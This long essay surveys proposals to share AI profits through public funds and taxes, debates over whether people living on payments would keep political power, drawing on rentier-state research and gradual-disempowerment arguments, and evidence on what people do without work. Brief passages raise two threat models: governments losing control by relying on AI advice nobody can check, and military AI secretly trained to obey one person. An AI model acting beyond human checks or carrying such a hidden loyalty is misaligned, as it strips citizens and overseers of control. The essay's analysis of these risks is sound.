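The bill's main proposal is popular, but the bill has little chance in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a July survey in which 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public fund. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law under the Republicans, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. A much smaller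 version seems more plausible, since President Trump has said he is exploring ways to give the public a stake, and his administration has already taken 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel.

| Source of the money | Yearly payment today | Rise in value needed to pay $12,000 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $5 per American | 2,400-fold | Talks reported in July, no agreement announced |
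| Anthropic's fund, if it paid all Americans | $10 per American | 1,200-fold | Announced in October, subject to stockholder approval |
| Sanders's fund | $820 per American | 15-fold | Before Congress, unlikely to pass |
| Altman's 2021 taxes | $6,800 per adult | 1.8-fold | Never adopted |

The first three rows assume a 4 per cent return, and the last uses Altman's asset values from 2021. His plan raises the most because it taxes nearly all large companies and all private land, whereas the others depend on AI companies alone. If competition passes most of the gains to customers, AI companies might be worth little while the landlords and manufacturers who use their products grow rich. A fund full of AI shares would then receive little of the gains.

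### Giving people the shares themselves

Diamandis thinks people should receive shares rather than payments, because "a paycheck gets spent" while shares compound. In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, Cannon (2026) makes a similar proposal for adults, modelled on the Trump Accounts that the government has opened for children. A personal account has the advantage that its owner can see it and would object if a politician tried to take it.

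A public fund can reinvest its returns too, so compounding does not depend on who holds the shares. People with no wages would also have to sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little during a severe economic crisis, and a small number of buyers built fortunes. Trump Accounts reduce this danger by locking donated shares for five years or until the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. But a lock does not help someone who has lost a job and needs the money now.

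### Politics at home and people abroad

Almost all these schemes need a law. Khosla made a similar point when he replied to Musk that abundance will make money irrelevant only if politics permits it. That condition also applies to Musk's own remedy. The summary of Sanders's bill quotes Musk as saying that the best answer to unemployment from AI is a universal high income "via checks issued by the Federal government". Congress would have to authorise those payments and decide who qualified, how much they got and whose taxes paid for them. When Diamandis asked Musk how the country could reach that point without unrest, Musk predicted that it would have both universal high income and unrest.

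Khosla's condition is harder to meet for people in other countries, because they cannot vote for the politicians who would set the payments. OpenAI's fund would pay American citizens, and Sanders's would pay people in America. The dividend in *Plan A* would be far larger, but most foreigners would get about a hundredth of what Americans got. Sanders's tax would also take half the shares that foreign pension funds hold in American AI companies. If his $7 trillion fund paid everyone in the world instead, each person would get $34 a year at a 4 per cent return.

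Poor countries could lose income as well as miss out on a dividend. South Korea, China and Bangladesh all began to grow richer by making goods for export at low wages, and the Philippines and India have done the same with call centres and office work. If machines in rich countries could sew shirts or answer customers more cheaply than workers in poor ones, companies would have less reason to move work abroad. Trammell and Patel therefore expect poor countries to stop catching up, which would prevent Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20 per cent growth unless those countries found something else to sell. Some have copper, lithium or cobalt that robot makers will need, although mineral wealth has often enriched only a government and a few companies.

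Cheap AI would help people abroad more reliably than a share of the profits would. A farmer in Malawi with a phone can use an AI medical adviser or tutor without owning any part of the company that made it, just as biologists around the world have used AlphaFold's database. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for companies to charge high prices or for governments to cut off a foreign country. But even if AI provides a free diagnosis, someone still has to pay for the medicine.

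Countries without AI companies can also buy shares in foreign ones. Norway's public fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the shares in the world's listed companies, including the large American technology firms, and would profit from AI even if Norway built no models. Buying shares takes savings, so this would help Norway and Saudi Arabia much more than Malawi.

Taxing the companies from abroad has proved difficult. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits wherever they earned them, but the United States later won an exemption from the main rules for its own companies. The global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel want would need the consent of the United States, which has the most to lose from it.

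Poor countries would then depend on gifts. Since 1970 rich countries have had a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, which most have never met. The United States gave about 0.2 per cent in 2024 and cut its aid sharply the next year. If American output grew tenfold, 0.7 per cent of it would be about $2.2 trillion a year, or $2,700 for each of the roughly 800 million people who now live on less than $3 a day. That would more than triple the income of almost all of them and leave Americans with 99.3 per cent of the larger output. American voters have not chosen to give the same percentage of today's output, which would provide about $270 a person each year, or about a quarter of an income of $3 a day.

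## Whether people living on payments would keep political power

Even if everyone received enough to live well, someone would have to decide the size of the next payment. Voters can influence such decisions today partly because governments need things from them. Several writers fear that advanced AI would end that need, and that people living on payments would then lose their say over both the payments and everything else.

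### Why rulers have shared power

The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers have shared power partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.
2. If AI and robots do the work, produce the revenue and guard the state, rulers no longer need people for these things.
3. Most people then live on a payment that somebody else chooses to make.
4. Whoever grants a payment can also cut it, and people would have nothing to withhold in return.

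There is good historical evidence that people gain rights when rulers depend on them. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in February 1918, during a war it could not have fought without them. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. Rulers also need people to carry out orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

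*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. Many countries with abundant oil or minerals grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government that gets its income from oil earns little extra by educating its people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason. To the objection that parents will always want human teachers, they answer that the demand might remain, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools.

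They think AI would have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so a far-sighted ruler builds up other industries. Pumping it also takes workers, who can go on strike, while a fully automated economy would have no workers. In the autumn of 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut the country's output from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which helped bring down the shah.

They think the sign to watch for is a change in where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to provide a share similar to oil's in Saudi Arabia, governments elsewhere would depend much less on their people. The United States is still far from that point, since taxes on personal income and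 payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

Drago and Laine add that a country taxing its AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. This disadvantage would be small if the payment were modest and growth were fast. In the previous section's fastest scenario, paying every American adult $12,000 would take only 2 per cent of output after ten years. The disadvantage would be much larger if voters wanted their payments to grow as fast as the economy.

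People can also have power without being useful to the government. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, but politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Since 2011 British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent, and have done so in all but one year. But a leader who wanted to ignore an election would need soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. Pensioners' votes are safe partly because those people could refuse, and if nobody's refusal mattered, only law and habit would protect the vote.

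### A loss of power that nobody plans

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants that outcome. It points out that people influence society deliberately, as when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence it because economies, cultures and states have always needed people to function, and so have had to keep them reasonably healthy and willing to take part. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, even if every system did exactly what its operator asked.

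A firm may replace its workers with cheaper AI just to keep up with its competitors. As wages shrink, households account for a smaller share of spending, so firms produce less for them and more for other firms and governments.

Culture could drift in a different way if AI produced most of what people read and watched. People have always made the songs, news and arguments that others hear, and a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. With AI producing most of this material, whatever held people's attention could keep spreading even if it left them lonelier or more hostile.

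The state would change through many small improvements. Officials who let AI assess benefit claims process more of them, and a police force that uses AI catches more criminals. After enough of these changes, a government could run the country without the cooperation of clerks, police officers or taxpayers. Its leaders might also lose control if they came to rely on AI advice that no human could check.

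The economy, culture and the state normally correct one another. When nineteenth-century factories maimed children, writers publicised it, the public grew angry and Parliament passed safety laws. Such correction would be harder if the companies at fault also produced most of the news and paid most of the taxes. Redistributing the gains from AI could protect people's incomes but reduce their political independence because, as Kulveit and colleagues observe, it would give the state more leverage over its citizens.

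*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a chain of plausible steps, but nobody has observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That is a large assumption, because for much of this time people could still vote to slow AI down, and AI advisers might help them notice what was happening. But each step would bring a benefit somebody wanted, and a country might fear falling behind if it stopped alone. Voters would therefore have to object before they had lost much, and keep objecting while life became more comfortable.

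### What oil money does to politics

Countries that live on oil income, which political scientists call "rentier states", are the closest thing to a test of this argument because their governments get most of their money without needing many citizens to earn it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, defines rents as income that comes from outside the country, takes little work to produce and goes mainly to the government. Tax revenue from a few highly automated AI companies would have at least the last two features.

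The Chinese sociologist Sun Liping thinks a society living on an AI-funded basic income might become the ultimate rentier state. He compares it with the oil-producing monarchies of the Persian Gulf. Ordinary people's work would not produce the wealth. The government would pay its citizens instead of taxing them, so it would not have to answer to them. The payments would also keep people obedient, as Gulf welfare does, by discouraging them from asking for jobs or rights. Sun expects citizens to have even less bargaining power than people in the Gulf have now. He objects to the belief that technology will bring paradise by itself, not to technology itself, so his remedy is to design institutions that share the benefits.

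Sun's point about taxes reverses the American colonists' slogan, "no taxation without representation", and has some experimental support. The economist Jonathan Weigel studied a campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, that collected property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. Paying tax evidently made some people more demanding, though the government did not necessarily give them what they asked for.

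Researchers disagree about whether oil has held back democracy worldwide. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argued that earlier studies had missed many ways in which countries with oil differ from others. Using records going back to 1800, Haber and Menaldo studied how each country changed as its resource income changed, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to keep countries undemocratic. They thought only eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources might have suffered politically.

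In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the effect began around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers as oil states. Most of the 53 countries had become more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo reported, but countries without oil had made much more progress.

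Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, seven foreign companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. In the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms, and rulers could then use the money to cut taxes and reward supporters. AI companies today keep most of what they earn, as the oil companies once did. If Andersen and Ross are right, taxes and public funds used to share the gains from AI could also free governments from depending on their citizens.

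Other studies find a weaker or more local effect. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combines the results of earlier research and finds that oil-rich countries do tend to be less democratic, but that the link varies a great deal between regions. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, finds no reliable long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, became democratic after the early 1980s, as did Indonesia. Michael Ross, who believes in the curse, thinks researchers have learned about as much as they can from this kind of data, and in *Politics of the resource curse* he recommends studying regions within countries instead.

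There is better evidence that oil helps some dictatorships survive than that it destroys democracies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 countries from the year their oil discoveries peaked. They compared each country with a weighted average of similar countries without such oil, weighted to match its earlier history. Democracy scores were on average 8 per cent lower than in the comparison groups, but India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, were not harmed. Guyana, which began pumping oil in 2019, seems to fit this pattern so far. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that oil has not transformed its politics as the theory predicts.

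An existing democracy does not always protect people's political power. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades, and Smith and Waldner note that oil arguably paid for them. In 2002–03, workers at the state oil company joined a strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. He dismissed about 18,000 of them, kept oil production going and stayed in power. He and his successor then dismantled much of the country's democracy.

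### The Gulf monarchies, Norway and Alaska

Gulf governments have often paid their citizens through jobs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that in 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates 90 per cent. A government can threaten to dismiss a critic from such a job. An unconditional basic income would be harder to use against one person, but a government could still reduce it for everyone. In 2011, as protests toppled rulers elsewhere in the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, pay and housing. In 2020, after the oil price collapsed, the Saudi government stopped a monthly allowance for state employees and tripled the main sales tax. Kuwait has an elected parliament, but in 2024 its emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution.

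The fear of revolt may explain why some dictators share oil money and others do not. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, because the president's circle kept most of the money. Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion in the early 1970s and needed to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would make rulers share wealth under advanced AI, because a ruler with automated surveillance and armed drones would have much less reason to fear one.

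Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. They cite the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who warns that other countries may find Norway's success hard to copy. When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and an active press. The government has also continued to depend on its people, because they pay high taxes and oil supplies only about 30 per cent of state revenue. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but weaker evidence that one would survive if most people's work no longer mattered.

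Alaska is closer to the future Sun describes. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the dividend, cutting each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto. The formula still in state law would have paid each resident well over $3,000 in 2025, but Alaskans received $1,000.

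The veto is a clear example of a government cutting a payment it had granted. But Alaskans kept their political power. In 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend, though the legislature would not pay it. Many legislators preferred a smaller dividend to a new income tax or deeper cuts in services, which is an ordinary budget disagreement. Alaskans also have a protection that people in an independent oil state lack, because federal courts would stop a governor who tried to cancel an election.

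### What could keep power with the public

Strong institutions could stop a government that no longer needs its people from neglecting them. The results from India, Colombia and Norway suggest that it helps to have such institutions before the money arrives. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI output, therefore urges governments to enact the tax while they still have a reason to care about citizens. (Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong, as Oman's child mortality suggests.) Drago and Laine want faster courts and legislatures, so that a president aided by AI cannot act before anyone can object. But the institutions that coped with oil had the support of people whose work still mattered. Many institutions are also already weakening. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, found that freedom declined worldwide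 in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

People who owned shares would receive dividends by right, instead of depending on payments that somebody else grants. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues that wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls, but it still warns that democracy could be at risk if workers own little capital. Shares do not always bring control, however. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta's shares but has more than half of the votes. Owners also need a state that respects their property. When governments took over the oil industry in the 1970s, some of the richest companies in the world could not stop them. A government might be slower to take shares from millions of voters, as long as it still feared losing their votes.

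Wide ownership of AI would address an earlier step in the argument by keeping people useful, or at least by preventing a few organisations from controlling everything that replaces them. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that need human direction for as long as possible. Later, each person would have AI agents that reflected their tastes and judgement and earned money for them, so the government would again raise its revenue by taxing individuals. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

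In 2025 Drago and Laine expected people and AI to remain partners for at least a few more years, and gave a popular coding tool as their example. Programming has since moved quickly towards agents that work unsupervised. If an agent earned as much without its owner's advice, the owner's income would in effect be an allowance. Someone with one computer would also struggle to compete with a company that had a million chips. Spreading powerful AI widely could also help terrorists, which is why Drago and Laine emphasise defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks. They reject central control of AI because they consider it the most likely route to the intelligence curse, so they would probably distrust the power that *Plan A* gives to governments.

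A constitutional guarantee would make payments harder to cut. If Alaska's constitution had protected the dividend as well as the fund, Walker could not have vetoed half of it. The guarantee would need to cover a share of national output, so that payments kept pace with growth, and be enforced by a court that the government obeyed. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, but it did not protect the people Stalin's police arrested over the next two years.

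Elections, property and constitutions all depend on somebody being able to refuse an illegal order. A country could keep enough people in its army and police for their refusal to matter. Alternatively, it could require military AI to reject illegal orders and let courts and opposition parties inspect the AI. The first option would put the country at a disadvantage if its rivals had faster, fully automated forces. The second would require inspectors to be sure that nobody had secretly trained the AI to obey one person.

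## What people would do with freed time

People with a secure income and secure rights would still have to fill their days. Advocates of abundance expect them to follow their curiosity, make art and spend time with one another, whereas Keynes feared a general nervous breakdown. No society has done without work, so the nearest evidence comes from people who lost their jobs, retired or received money without having to earn it.

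### Three trials of unconditional cash

In a cash trial, researchers give some people a regular payment with no conditions and compare them with similar people who receive little or nothing. Three recent trials differ widely in who received the payments and how large they were.

| | United States | Germany | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 people aged 21–40 on low incomes | 107 people aged 21–40 living alone on below-average incomes | All adults in the chosen villages |
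| Monthly payment | $1,000 | €1,200 | About $22.50 |
| Length | Three years | Three years | Two or twelve years, or a single lump sum |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people who received $50 a month | 1,580 people who received only a fee for answering surveys | Villages without payments |

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman founded and helped to fund, organised the American trial. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group. Most of the difference came from people who had no job at all, since the share in work was 3.9 percentage points lower among recipients. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much.

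Recipients spent the extra time mainly on leisure. Their phone-app diaries showed no increase in time spent on self-improvement, exercise or childcare, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even small increases. Recipients in their twenties may have studied more, but recipients overall did not earn more degrees. More had ideas for a business, but it is unclear whether more started one. Single parents cut their working hours the most, by 2.8 hours a week, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Recipients felt better than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third.

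The German recipients fared much better. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that the average recipient was more satisfied with life than about two-thirds of the comparison group, and had a stronger sense of purpose than about 60 per cent of it. Recipients spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and slept at least an hour a week longer. They saved about a third of the money and gave away 7 or 8 per cent. Most of the improvement in wellbeing remained 18 months after the payments stopped.

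Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Basic Income and Labor Supply* that employment did not fall among people who received a basic income, and that the number taking courses rose slightly. DW reports that recipients went on working about 40 hours a week on average, although some spent their first payments freely.

Bohmann's team think the German payment did more than the American one because each recipient lived alone and controlled all of it. The American households had three members on average, so $1,000 came to about $333 each. Germans also have nearly universal health insurance, so they may have been freer to use the money to change their lives. Both explanations are plausible, but neither trial tested them. The German sample was small and came from more than two million volunteers, many of whom presumably liked the idea of a basic income.

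The charity GiveDirectly funds a basic income trial in Kenya that covers 14,474 households (Innovations for Poverty Action, *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income in Kenya*). *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports that people there did not work less overall. They moved from wage work to self-employment, and villages with payments had more businesses and higher revenues. This is good evidence against the fear that poor people stop working when they receive money. But it is weaker evidence about how people would use their time if machines could run their businesses better than they could, since that situation is very different from finally being able to afford to open a shop.

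### From a trial to a world without jobs

A three-year payment gives people good reason to keep their jobs, because they will need work when it ends. American recipients took more steps to find work in the final year, and the employment gap between them and the comparison group seemed to narrow. A permanent payment would probably lead more people to stop working, especially if they could live on it. The American payment raised household income by only about 40 per cent. The longest Kenyan payments last twelve years, but at 75 cents a day they are too small for almost anyone to stop working.

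Everyone around the recipients also kept working. A recipient who took a day off would have found most friends busy, and people still judged one another by their jobs. If nobody had a job, people would have more company in their free time and feel less ashamed of having it. In British data, the economist Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed men were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also unemployed. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement became more satisfied with their lives, even though their daily routines had hardly changed, apparently because nobody expects pensioners to have jobs.

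Some of these considerations suggest that universal joblessness would be better than the trials imply, and others suggest it would be worse, so the trials are a poor guide to which is true. The trials also let people choose whether to work, and the Germans who gained a sense of purpose mostly had jobs as well as money. Their experience is closer to a future in which AI makes people rich enough to turn down bad work than to one in which nobody needs their work.

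### What jobs provide besides pay

In 1929 the textile factory that supported Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed. When researchers arrived two years later, nobody had work in 367 of the 478 households. *Marienthal*, the 1933 study by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes people who had unlimited free time but did less with it than before. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60 per cent, despite a discount for the unemployed, while those to a lighter paper that cost more fell by only 27 per cent. The park became overgrown because nobody looked after it.

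The researchers timed people in the main street from behind a window and asked others to write down what they did each hour. Most of the men did not wear a watch, and nearly two-thirds stopped at least twice along the way. One man's entry for the hour before lunch was "in the meantime midday comes around". The women's days were full, since they still had to cook, clean and mend clothes they could not afford to replace. Many nevertheless wanted to go back to the factory, and not just for the money. One said that, alone between her own four walls, she wasn't really alive.

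Marienthal is a powerful warning, but poverty explains much of what happened there. Families had lost about three-quarters of their income, and some ate cats and dogs. The authorities also withdrew relief from anyone who earned anything, including a man who had played the mouth organ for money. A basic income would have let him keep both the payment and his earnings. There were also signs of recovery, such as the theatre club putting on four productions in 1929, when people feared they would starve, and ten in 1930.

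Marie Jahoda later developed the study into a theory that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status, and a reason to be active. People can get some of these elsewhere, but she thought only employment provided enough of all five. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined the studies that had tested the theory. Employed people reported more of all five than unemployed people did. Together with money, the five accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in mental health.

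Students came closer to employed people than retired people did, although most students aren't paid to study. A university gives its students a timetable, company and a goal, so a job is evidently not the only way to get these things. But most students expect their degree to lead to a job, and might work less hard if it didn't.

Austria has since run the opposite experiment in Marienthal. In 2020 it began offering a guaranteed job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes the village. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) found that the jobs improved people's wellbeing in ways that went beyond income, but did not improve their physical health. According to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), nearly everyone offered a job accepted it, and participants had more structure, social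 contact and sense of purpose. After subtracting benefit savings and extra tax revenue, the scheme cost about €220 per participant a month.

Kasy, who also worked on the German cash trial, and Lehner conclude that a basic income and guaranteed jobs suit different people. Cash gives more freedom to people whose lives already have some structure, while those without it can get it from a job. But advanced AI would make those jobs unnecessary. A man who repairs his neighbours' furniture knows they need his work. If a robot could do it better in a minute, the job would still get him out of the house, but he might feel that people were humouring him.

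### Retirement, lottery wins and television

Retired people are a difficult case for Jahoda's theory. Paul's team found that they lacked the five benefits of work almost as much as unemployed people did, yet the British surveys Crafts cites show high life satisfaction at 70. One difference is that retired people were much less short of money than unemployed people. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, cites research in which lower-income workers felt more purpose after they retired, presumably because many of their jobs had offered little of it. If so, losing work would hurt a surgeon more than a warehouse packer, provided both had enough money.

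Lottery winners also receive money without working for it, and most of them keep working. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1 per cent of the prize, so a person who won a million kronor earned roughly 10,000 kronor a year less. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) surveyed Swedish winners five to 22 years after their win and found that large prizes had increased their life satisfaction but had little effect on their mental health. Results from other lottery studies conflict on both points.

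When people get more free time, they tend to spend a lot of it resting and watching television. Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis (2013) studied how Americans used the hours of paid work they lost in the recession that began in 2007. About half of the time went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30 per cent to housework and similar tasks. Some also went to education, health and childcare. The recession may have left these people too worried to take up new pursuits, but the American cash recipients, who had more money and less to fear, did not take up self-improvement either.

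Leisure does not necessarily bring people together, either. Stevenson reports that the average American spent 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 in 2020. The pandemic explains part of the fall, but most of it came earlier, and Americans did not lose free time over those years. Screens are an obvious possible explanation. The German recipients did see more of their friends, so people with money and time can choose to spend that time together. But an AI that is always available and never dull would compete for that time.

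Stevenson also distinguishes happiness from purpose. People in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and each percentage rise in income is associated with a similar gain in satisfaction. But in surveys across 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely to consider their lives meaningful, a difference that disappears when researchers control for religion. In Japan, people with a strong sense of *ikigai* (a reason for living) volunteer more and take a greater part in their communities. Volunteering may give people purpose, or purpose may lead people to volunteer, but larger payments would play little part in either case.

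Housework is a precedent for machines taking over work without freeing anyone's time. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the drudgery, but families came to expect cleaner clothes and more elaborate meals. American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week in 1965. Stevenson thinks AI may first affect office work in the same way, with more reports and shorter deadlines. Many housewives also felt that their remaining work had lost its point, a complaint Betty Friedan made famous in *The Feminine Mystique* (1963). One remedy was paid employment, which would not be available to people replaced by AI.

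### When nothing needs doing

Friedan's readers could find other useful work, but in *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would be left if people could not. He assumes that the arrival of AI has gone well, people govern themselves wisely and technology has reached its limits. In the first stage, which he calls shallow redundancy, machines take over paid work. People can still exercise, study, cook and raise children, and these activities still achieve something.

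Deep redundancy begins when machines make effort outside paid work unnecessary too. A treatment would keep the body fit, a change to the brain would teach Italian overnight, and a robot would comfort a crying child better than a parent can. People could still run or study, but they would no longer need to do so to get healthy or learn. Most leisure has some practical aim, so people would lose far more than their jobs.

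Bostrom offers five possible sources of value in such a world:

- People could feel pleasure all the time, because technology could remove boredom and pain.
- Their pleasure could come from things worth enjoying, such as beauty, friendship and understanding.
- They could be active for the sake of the activity, as people are when they dance.
- They could set themselves goals that require their own effort. A golfer who wants to win cannot pick up the ball and drop it in the hole.
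- They could respond to other people's wishes and traditions. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer is no substitute.

The first, pleasure, is the easiest to achieve and the least reassuring, since the citizens of *Brave New World* had plenty of it. The last depends least on pretending that something needs doing, because the friend's wish is real and only one person can satisfy it. But she might come to prefer the machine's voice, which would leave her guest with nothing to do. Bostrom's problem would also arise only well beyond the kind of abundance that Amodei or Altman describes. In a country with cheap goods and no jobs, lonely people would still want visitors and children would still want their own parents.

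The Irish philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most jobs harm people by leaving them insecure, putting them under an employer's control and taking over the rest of their lives, and that these harms are hard to fix. He is much more worried about machines that also make discoveries and solve social problems, because people could then enjoy the results but would have had no part in achieving them.

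Danaher considers whether people could merge with technology to keep up with machines, or stop competing and devote themselves to games and virtual worlds. He prefers the second option. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's broad definition of a game, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", which covers mountaineering as well as chess. Skill, courage and friendship can be real in a game even when the goal is arbitrary. Danaher also adapts Nozick's framework so that people could choose among many virtual worlds instead of having to share one.

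Suits himself doubted that games would satisfy everyone. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he imagined a utopia in which people have nothing to do but play games. Some of them cannot bear the thought, so they persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. A doctor might likewise enjoy a simulated epidemic but miss knowing that someone was alive because of her. No game can replace that, although it would be strange to wish for more disease so that doctors could feel useful.

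Amodei is less troubled than these philosophers. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that he enjoys video games, swimming and talking to friends without caring that somebody else is better at them. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a difficult project even if an AI could do it better. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that society will have to stop tying people's sense of worth to the economic value they produce. A reviewer for Daily Maverick (2024) suspected that Amodei was not very sure of his answer.

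Amodei is right that people rarely need to be the best, but being second-best is different from being unnecessary. The thousandth-best translator in a country is useful today because the best one cannot translate everything, whereas an AI can be copied as many times as customers want. Amodei also has a job that gives him plenty of purpose alongside his hobbies. Retirement is better evidence of how people fare with hobbies alone, and it is fairly encouraging for those who have money and friends.

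### Curiosity when the answer already exists

Scientists are among the first to see a machine surpass them, though they might seem the people best prepared for a life of curiosity. When AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Landymore reported confusion among mathematicians. The proof settled whether the hypothesis is true, but people who wanted to know why it is true still had the work of understanding the proof for themselves.

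Mathematicians met a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They had a computer check nearly 2,000 cases, far more than a person could follow. In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the mathematician William Thurston said the controversy that followed came from people wanting to understand the proof as well as know the result was true, and had little to do with doubts about the result. He thought the purpose of mathematics was to improve human understanding, and a machine that explains its proofs could serve that purpose very well.

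Thurston also saw what can happen to a field when one researcher is much faster than the rest. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. Some told him that people were warning students away because he was "cleaning out" the field. He blamed his papers, which gave results without teaching others how he thought, rather than a lack of good problems. In his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing his methods, and many people joined him. But they could still prove new theorems, which would be harder alongside an AI that could prove them too.

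In a 1981 BBC interview, the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not care for honours, because the real prize of research was "the pleasure of finding the thing out". When he died, his blackboard had a reminder on it to know how to solve every problem that had already been solved. A library of AI proofs would give someone like that a lifetime of puzzles. But Feynman gave the interview long after he had won a Nobel Prize, and he also described a second reward, seeing other people use his work.

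Being first matters a lot to most scientists. In June 1858 Charles Darwin received a paper in which Alfred Russel Wallace had independently worked out natural selection. Darwin wrote to a friend that all his originality would be "smashed", though he understood the theory as well as before. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that such distress is more than vanity, because science rewards original discoveries with recognition, and researchers take recognition as a sign that they have done their job. AI could take away this reward but leave scientists the pleasure of understanding.

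Many people want both to understand a problem and to be the person who solves it. Andrew Wiles had both motives when he spent seven years working, largely in secret, on Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem he had loved since he was ten. If a machine could have produced a proof overnight, he might have studied it eagerly for a month, but it is hard to imagine him spending seven years finding his own.

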